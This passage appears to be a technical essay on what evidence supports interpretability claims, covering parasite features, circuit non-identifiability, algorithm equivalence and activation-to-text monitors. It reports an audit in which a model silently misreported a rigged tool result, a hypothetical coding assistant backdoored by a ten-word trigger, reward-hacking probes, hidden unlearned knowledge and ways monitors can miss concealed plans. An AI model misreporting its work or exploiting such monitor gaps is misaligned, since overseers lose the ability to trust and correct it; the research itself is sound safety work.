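The false algorithm passes whenever the two genders differ. The paper calls gender a discriminative direction here because it separates the inputs into two classes. It calls number a steering direction because moving far enough along it determines the output. A parasite feature is a link that a map makes between a discriminative direction and a steering direction that are causally unrelated in the network.

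The main theorem gives conditions under which a linear map can make this link. If the two directions are at right angles, the map needs a multiplier λ, which was 1.5 in the example, with

(M + t) / 2d < λ < G / S.

A swap between classes changes the discriminative value by more than 2d and must move the state by at least M + t along the steering direction, where M is the largest value that occurs naturally and t is the threshold for changing the output. A swap within a class changes the discriminative value by at most S and must move the state by less than G, the smallest distance from any natural state to a threshold. A λ that meets both requirements exists when the classes are far apart and each is tightly clustered.

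A rotation has no free multiplier, so it needs stricter conditions. In the example, a 45° rotation would move "the man" only to (0, 0), which is not far enough. If the gender neuron took the values −3 and +3, the same rotation would work.

As with unrestricted maps, the network must also already solve the task, which is why the last row of the table fails. (The published theorem omits this condition, and its proof also assumes that a move that crosses no threshold leaves the output unchanged.) The condition fails for gender and verbs, but it can hold when a false algorithm gives the right answers.

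### Two experiments

The researchers looked for parasite features in real models without adding any neurons. Their maps rotate the whole state and then apply a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, which makes them only slightly more flexible than rotations.

The first experiment trained maps to make a subject's gender control the verb in Pythia-1B, using 400 pairs of sentences, and tested them on 50 new ones. The more flexible maps had a strong effect, larger than that of rotations, and layer 4 gave the best results. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best flexible map raised the odds of the intended verb about 17-fold, compared with about 8-fold for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both raised the odds about 12-fold, so a rotation alone may sometimes find a parasite.

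The second experiment concerns a serious proposal by researchers that Llama-3.1-8B might store whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had not revealed such a variable, but the flexible maps appeared to, with the best results in layer 20. These maps were trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000.

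Three controls suggest that they had found a parasite:

- **False targets:** The researchers trained maps to change the answer by n instead of 10, for every n from 1 to 9. Accuracy was at least 96.6% in every case. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 when there is a carry.
- **Geometry:** They moved states around the two learned coordinates and recorded the answers. Inputs with and without a carry separated along one direction, but the answer changed along another at right angles to it. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, each class of inputs already lay in the region that produces its own verb.
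- **Removal:** Deleting the two coordinates reduced accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% on average.

The false targets are the most convincing of these, because they show that the maps would succeed whether or not the model stored a carry. They do not rule out a stored carry, and the paper allows that one might exist in a non-linear form. The removal test is weaker, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

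Both directions that make up a parasite feature can differ from those in Makelov and colleagues' illusion. The discriminative direction may be used elsewhere in the model, so removing the part that later weights ignore would not expose the problem. The steering direction may also be active on ordinary inputs. The parasite-features paper treats the earlier illusion as a special case, but its definition requires the two directions to be "causally unrelated", a term it does not define formally. Causal unrelatedness is easy to judge for gender and verb number but much harder to judge for two parts of an arithmetic calculation.

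### Several explanations for one network

An explanation can also be correct without being the only correct one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls this problem non-identifiability. Its exhaustive searches of small networks show that more than one circuit, and more than one algorithm, can fit the same network.

A network with four hidden neurons is small enough to search by hand. It has to say whether two bits differ, and its neurons compute:

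- P: at least one bit is 1
- Q: both bits are 1
- R: only the first bit is 1
- S: only the second bit is 1

The network outputs "yes" when P − Q + R + S is positive. Of the 16 possible sets of neurons, six give the right answer on every input when we set the other neurons to 0. The two minimal sets are {P, Q}, which computes "at least one but not both", and {R, S}, which computes "only the first or only the second".

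Two people who each stop after finding one circuit could report different algorithms. Intervening on the full network shows that neither algorithm is complete. Under the first circuit's algorithm, setting P to 0 on the input 1, 0 should change the answer to "no", but R keeps it at "yes". This kind of non-identifiability arises partly from testing a circuit with everything else switched off.

A variable's location can be ambiguous even when the algorithm is not. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, a direction with weights v1, v2 and v3 passes the swap test whenever (v1 + v3)(2v2 + v3) = 1. Infinitely many directions of length 1 satisfy this equation, including h3 and the "illusory" one.

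Some differences between explanations are harmless. Two researchers might assign B1 (whether the first pair matches) to the same four neurons but use different coordinates within that group. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove exactly which changes of representation are always safe. Given a division of a network's variables into blocks, a change preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it

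1. recodes each block separately and invertibly, and
2. then at most moves the coordinates to new positions, keeping track of which block each belongs to.

The proof that no other change is safe uses the abstraction that keeps every block's complete value. A change preserves this abstraction only if we can recover each old block from a single new block, which is possible only if the change does not mix the old blocks together.

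Replacing (x1, x2) with (XOR(x1, x2), x2), for example, mixes two blocks of one bit each. "Set x1 to 0" then becomes "copy the second value into the first", which no longer fixes a variable at a constant. The recoded XNOR circuit failed constructive abstraction for the same reason. A change that mixes blocks can still happen to preserve a particular abstraction. If the high-level variable is XOR(x1, x2), flipping both bits whenever a third bit from another block is 1 leaves that variable unchanged.

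Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the result with small networks trained to compress and reconstruct artificial data. They trained a reference network and ten others, and kept the four of those ten that reconstructed the data well enough. An edit to one concept in the reference network carried over to all four, with errors of at most 1.2% of the variance in the data. The theorem assumes we already have a correct abstraction, so we can use it to show that two explanations are equivalent but not that either is true.

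### Activations the network never produces

On ordinary inputs, the small network's first and third neurons are always equal and its second is always 0. The illusory swap breaks this pattern by producing (3, 2, 1), but the swap of h3 also breaks it by producing (1, 0, 5). If we rejected every intervention that leads to an unnatural state, we would reject both.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* avoids this by distinguishing harmless from harmful divergence, but that distinction depends on how we describe the network. Both unnatural states differ from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only by amounts that cancel in the output. They look different from each other only if we take the individual neurons as given and object to switching on h2.

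An interchange intervention can still be valid when it creates a combination of values that no input produces. This often happens when we check that two variables are separate, because we have to change one without the other. In those cases, a successful swap shows only that we can control the output by making that swap.

A check for unnatural activations can also miss a false explanation. In the example with gender and number, the swap turned "the man" into a feminine plural state, much like the state for "the women". That state is ordinary, although no sentence with a singular subject should lead to it.

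### Which checks help?

The evidence for each of these checks comes from only a few cases.

| Check | What it can reveal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole component as well | an effect that the rest of the component normally cancels | separated the two locations in GPT-2, but a genuine direction can also exceed the whole |
| Remove the part that later weights ignore | a dormant direction | worked in GPT-2, failed in the three-neuron network, and can miss parasite features |
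| Train the same maps on false targets | maps that are too flexible | exposed the problem with two-digit addition, but did not show whether the carry exists |
| Delete the learned directions | directions that the task does not need | consistent with a parasite in addition, though the model may have compensated |
| Search for rival explanations | non-identifiability | exhaustive search is practical only for very small networks |
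| Measure how unnatural the activations are | possible hidden pathways | cannot by itself separate harmless from harmful cases |

Training on false targets is probably the best of these to use routinely, because it needs no prior knowledge of how the network works, but it requires a false target as hard to fit as the real one. If DAS can make a carry change the answer by 7 as easily as by 10, we learn very little from its success with 10.

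## Which criterion does each kind of interpretability claim need?

The right criterion is the weakest one that supports the claim. Someone who claims to "understand" how a model adds two numbers may mean only that they can predict its answers, or that they know its whole algorithm, which takes much more evidence to show. The table covers seven common claims.

| Claim | Weakest criterion that supports it |
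|---|---|
| The description predicts outputs on familiar inputs | its outputs agree with the network's on a fresh sample |
| The description holds for every input | soundness over the whole input set |
| The network uses this internal variable | changing the variable has the predicted effect |
| The network runs this algorithm | constructive abstraction, through a restricted map |
| Two networks run the same algorithm | the two algorithms have the same implementations, at a fixed level of detail |
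| Editing here will have this effect | the edit has the effect in fresh tests |
| The account will survive new inputs or further training | the same map still works after the change |

### Predicting outputs on familiar inputs

To claim that a language model simulates a coin, it is enough to compare outputs. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) uses causal abstraction to define this kind of simulation. An observer chooses some prompts, such as "flip a coin", and decides which words in the reply count as heads and tails. The simulation succeeds if the replies have the distribution the observer expects from a coin. The definition allows interventions, but the paper's examples don't use them.

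In one example, a model simulating a coin toss gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. If the software draws words at random with these probabilities, the coin is nearly fair. If it always picks the likelier word, every toss comes up heads. Comparing the model's probabilities is therefore too weak a test, and we have to compare the replies that people see. Requiring a variable inside the model that corresponds to the coin's starting position would be too strict, because someone who only wants a fair toss doesn't need one.

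The test inputs should be new and come from the same source as the inputs we care about. If 300 of them produce no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

### Claims about every input

A low error rate does not support a claim that a model "never" does something. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs will miss the fault 99% of the time.

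Interchange interventions on sampled inputs have the same weakness. Suppose a coding assistant writes safe code unless the prompt contains a certain ten-word phrase. If no sampled prompt contains the phrase, the neurons that detect it have the value "absent" in every run. Swapping their values between runs changes nothing, so the assistant can pass every test.

What we need is soundness, which requires the description to allow everything the network does on any input in the stated range. The description can be loose. Suppose a network controls a valve that must never open more than 80%, and we prove that the opening always stays between 20% and 75%. The true range may be only 40% to 60%, but the proof is still good enough. Bisimulation would require us to find exactly what the network does, which the safety claim does not need. (A claim that the output never depends on some fact is a hyperproperty,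 so it needs a sound comparison of pairs of runs.)

Researchers have produced compact proofs of this kind for small transformers. In *Research agenda*, Jenner doubts that anyone will be able to formally verify the most important properties of neural networks. For a large language model, the evidence usually supports a claim about the failure rate on a stated kind of input.

### Using a variable

A variable can predict what a network does even if the network does not use it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. The company built probes to detect the signal, and such a probe can be a good alarm whether or not the signal affects the model. To show that the signal contributes to the cheating, we would have to change the signal and see whether the model cheats more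 or less.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used interventions to find the part of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations that determined its answers to factual questions. They then trained a probe on the rest of the activations to predict whether an answer would be right. Given one right and one wrong answer, this probe ranked the right one higher about 86% of the time. That score therefore does not show which part of the activations determined the answers.

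A claim that a model uses a variable needs causal abstraction with a very small high-level model, in which the input determines that variable and the variable determines the output. Requiring the whole algorithm would be too strict, because we can show that a bank's model uses an applicant's postcode without knowing how it combines the postcode with everything else. But a successful swap of the variable's value may also come from a dormant direction or a parasite feature, so we still need checks such as training the same maps on false targets.

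### Running an algorithm

A network can use every variable in an algorithm without running that algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe a system that runs two different computations side by side and averages their outputs. If we allow interventions only on the system's inputs and outputs, each computation counts as an abstraction of the whole system.

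Suppose the two halves are the XNOR circuit and the counter of 1s. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, both output 0. If we fix B2 (whether the second pair matches) at 1, the circuit's half outputs 1 and the counter's half still outputs 0. The average rises from 0 to 0.5, so the system uses B2. But the XNOR circuit alone would output 1, so it does not describe the whole system.

This claim fails under constructive abstraction, which tests every such intervention and keeps the variables in separate parts of the network. Sutter and colleagues' theorem means the map must also be restricted. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, point to another problem with a loose map. They think what a structure represents depends partly on which algorithm it belongs to, so a map that allows too many algorithms may also allow too many claims about what the network represents.

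We should not require the map to cover activations that no input produces, or the network to take exactly as many steps as the algorithm. Either condition would wrongly rule out the hand-built ReLU network.

### Two networks, one algorithm

Sun and Toneva ask whether we can tell that two networks run the same algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. This could save work, because an explanation of a small model would also apply to a large one that runs the same algorithm. They call two algorithms equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

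The distance between two algorithms is the distance between their sets of implementations, which is the furthest that any member of either set is from the nearest member of the other. If implementations were points on a line, the sets {0, 1, 2} and {0, 1, 5} would be 3 apart, because 5 is 3 away from 2, the nearest member of the first set.

We can't list every implementation of an unknown algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate the answer from samples:

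1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Check whether the first variant's activations are closer to those of its sibling or to those of the other network. (Two sets of activations are close if a linear function of each predicts the other well.)
3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat both comparisons n times.

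If the sibling is at least as close in s of the 2n comparisons, the score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

If siblings are always closer, s = 2n and the score is 0. If they are closer only half the time, s = n and the score is 1, which means the activations do not distinguish the two networks.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to say whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms. Four sort the list and then check it, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. They turned each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. (As described, one of the sorting algorithms checks only that neighbouring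 numbers differ by the same amount, so it would also accept ten 5s.)

Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms. The score therefore also reflects broad similarities between algorithms. The 0.43 average seems to include each algorithm's comparison with itself, so the average for two different sorting algorithms is probably lower.

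The second test used language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model and compared them on 200 sentences. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

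This matches the earlier studies but is weaker evidence than the first test. GPT-2 and Pythia also had different training data, so the models in each family may have similar activations for reasons unrelated to this task. Two pairs from different families, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 Small, also had raised scores. Sun and Toneva are unsure why, but suggest that the parts of these models that copy the name to the output may be similar.

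They also prove bounds that relate the distance between two algorithms, d(A₁, A₂), to the distance between two networks' activations, r:

(r − e) / (c + 1) ≤ d(A₁, A₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + e′.

Here e and e′ collect approximation errors, and c measures how much a small change in a network can change its activations. κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same algorithm. If κ₁ and κ₂ are both 5, then even identical activations guarantee only that the algorithms are within 10 of each other. Very different activations are therefore stronger evidence that two algorithms differ than similar activations are evidence that they match.

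The definition works only if we fix the level of detail. If we can describe each network as a single step from input to output, any two networks with the same outputs run the same algorithm, so merge sort and bubble sort would be equivalent. If we must describe the full network and allow only one way of matching the two networks, they are equivalent only when their weights are identical. This is too strict, because two networks that both run merge sort would count as running different algorithms if their weights differed.

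### Editing a network

A claim about an edit's effect needs a test of that edit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) shows why reading the activations is not enough. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses one language model to turn activations into text and another to turn the text back into activations.

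Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to finish a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's text mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme the model then used. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the text and changed related words, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. With a strong enough edit, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". Being able to predict the rhyme from the text did not guarantee that changing the text would change the rhyme.

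This claim is about what the edit does, not how the network normally works, so it doesn't require an account of how the model plans its rhymes, and even a dormant direction is acceptable. The tests should still compare the edit with random edits and check for side effects. In another experiment, the model had to name an odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text made odd answers more common than a random edit did, and the model still always answered with a number.

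Claims about detection and claims about control need separate tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons in language models and used them both to detect harmful text and to steer the model's behaviour. The neurons were usually worse at detection than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

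### New inputs and further training

Huang and colleagues tested whether a variable found on familiar inputs helps predict which answers a model will get wrong on unfamiliar ones. They changed the inputs for each of five tasks in two ways, such as adding typing errors or rewording the prompt. The changes lowered the model's accuracy but didn't alter the right way to solve each task.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still computes the variable in the usual way. For sentences like the one about Anna and Ben, the variable records whether the giver was named first or second. Suppose the new input is "Iker and Ane found a key. Iker gave it to". The method copies the variable's value from this run into several familiar sentences that the model completes correctly, including "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to". Since Iker was named first, the model should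 now choose the second name, "Ben". The more often these swaps work, the more likely the model's answer about Iker and Ane is to be right.

The table shows one change for each task. Each score is the chance that the method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Confidence" is the probability the model gives its own answer, using the best of four versions. The ordinary probe reads the activations at the last word of the prompt.

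| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Probe on the causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? (new currency format) | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Who received the object? (names from another language) | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Factual questions (different examples in the prompt) | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions (distracting text) | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
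| Following an instruction (reworded prompt) | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes to the inputs, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods' average. On familiar inputs, it beat confidence and the ordinary probe on only two of the five tasks. Knowing which variable the model uses therefore helped most when the inputs changed. A drawback is that the method has to run the model once for every familiar sentence it uses.

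A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on familiar inputs is not enough for this claim. Huang and colleagues found that locations with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some early layers had a high IIA but predicted errors on new inputs poorly, probably because the model computes the variables in those layers correctly even when it later gets the answer wrong.

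An account of how the model handles names from another language can be correct even if it fails for a story with three people, so requiring it to hold for every input would be too strict. But researchers have to state which changes their claim covers, and the changes Huang and colleagues made were fairly mild.

They did not test further training. None of the four definitions covers it directly, because each compares systems whose rules stay fixed. We could extend them by treating training as another kind of intervention and requiring the algorithm to remain an abstraction of the updated network. The map should stay the same as before training, because if we learn a new one each time, we may find the old algorithm again even after the network has changed how it works. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in earlier training, which is some reason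 to expect that old maps will often still work.

### Does the process matter in itself?

Jenner thinks internal structure matters mainly because it helps us find descriptions of behaviour that hold across many inputs, and hopes that a good enough definition of a useful abstraction will lead to descriptions of the internal process "for free". The descriptions need not be readable. For example, a program could check whether a network handles a new input with the same mechanism as earlier ones, even if nobody understands the mechanism.

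Shone and Dunlap's work on unlearning supports this view. Unlearning methods are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and developers can test them by checking that the model fails questions about it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model that still has the knowledge could get the same test score as one that has lost it, but might reveal the knowledge in response to another prompt. Looking inside the model is useful here because it helps predict behaviour that the test did not cover.

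In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress empirically. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

The opposing view is that we sometimes want to understand the process for its own sake. Cognitive scientists want to know how people think, and a perfect forecast of people's behaviour would not tell them. Lindsey gives the more practical example of investigations into AI misconduct, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

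For example, in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492. The model reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. It might have planned to deceive the user, or just relied on an answer it had already worked out. The NLA's text supported the second explanation, since references to deception appeared only at the misreported answer, not before it. A separate method, which traces how features inside the model affect its output, also showed that the model had computed the answer in advance.

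Jenner could reply that we care about the difference because a model that plans to deceive is more dangerous in other situations. This is probably most of the reason, but not all of it. Even if we had a proof that the model would never misreport a result again, we could still ask whether it had tried to deceive anyone this time, and the proof would not show this. A safety guarantee therefore needs only a sound description, however little it resembles the network, but explaining a particular action requires evidence about the variables the network used.

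### Monitors that turn activations into text

Lindsey argues that developers increasingly need monitors that read a model's activations, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. NLAs are one way to build such monitors, but their training does not directly reward true statements. Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so an NLA's developers cannot check its explanations directly. They count an explanation as good if a second model can reconstruct the activation from it.

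Reconstruction is a weak criterion because false text can still allow perfect reconstruction. Suppose an activation has one value for singular subjects and another for plural ones. If the first model always writes "cat" for singular and "dog" for plural, the second can reconstruct every activation perfectly. Training makes such private codes less likely, because both models first learn from ordinary summaries and a penalty then discourages the first from drifting too far from its initial style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the text or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

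The text still contains many false statements about what the model has read, and further training did not reduce their rate. Statements about general themes are more reliable than those about specific details, and statements that recur at several points are more likely to be true. But these findings concern statements about the prompt, which anyone can check. We do not know whether they also hold for statements about what the model believes or intends.

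Users of such a monitor may make several different claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Flagged transcripts are more likely to involve the behaviour | detection and false-alarm rates on new transcripts from real use |
| The model had this thought and acted on it | changing the thought changes the action, and an independent method agrees |
| A transcript without a flag is safe | a low miss rate on models known to hide the behaviour |
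| The monitor will work on the next model | the same tests, repeated after each round of training |

The evidence is best for the first claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs can reveal a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. The NLA's text mentioned testing more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. Both comparisons change the prompt, so a tool that only detected test-like prompts would give the same results. A third experiment is more informative because it changed the model's activations directly, and the NLA's text again changed as expected.

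False alarms could be a problem. The researchers read the activations at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if the text at any of those points mentioned a test. If the chance of a false mention were 0.1% at each point, this rule would flag about 5% of ordinary transcripts. At that rate, a monitor that caught every case of a behaviour occurring in one transcript in 1,000 would still raise about 49 false alarms for each real one. In the experiment, the rule flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing tests.

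The claim that the model acted on a thought needs separate evidence in each case. The rhyme and reward experiments provide some, because editing the text changed what the model did. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's text suggested that the model had wrongly decided the user was a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. This is good evidence because it does not depend on the NLA.

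The evidence is much weaker for treating a model as safe when the text mentions no problem. The text captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations of only one layer, so a hidden plan could be in the part it missed. NLAs helped automated auditors discover why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, but one such model is not enough to estimate how often a monitor would miss a problem.

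Any result may also stop holding as models change. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses monitors based on activation-to-text tools but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
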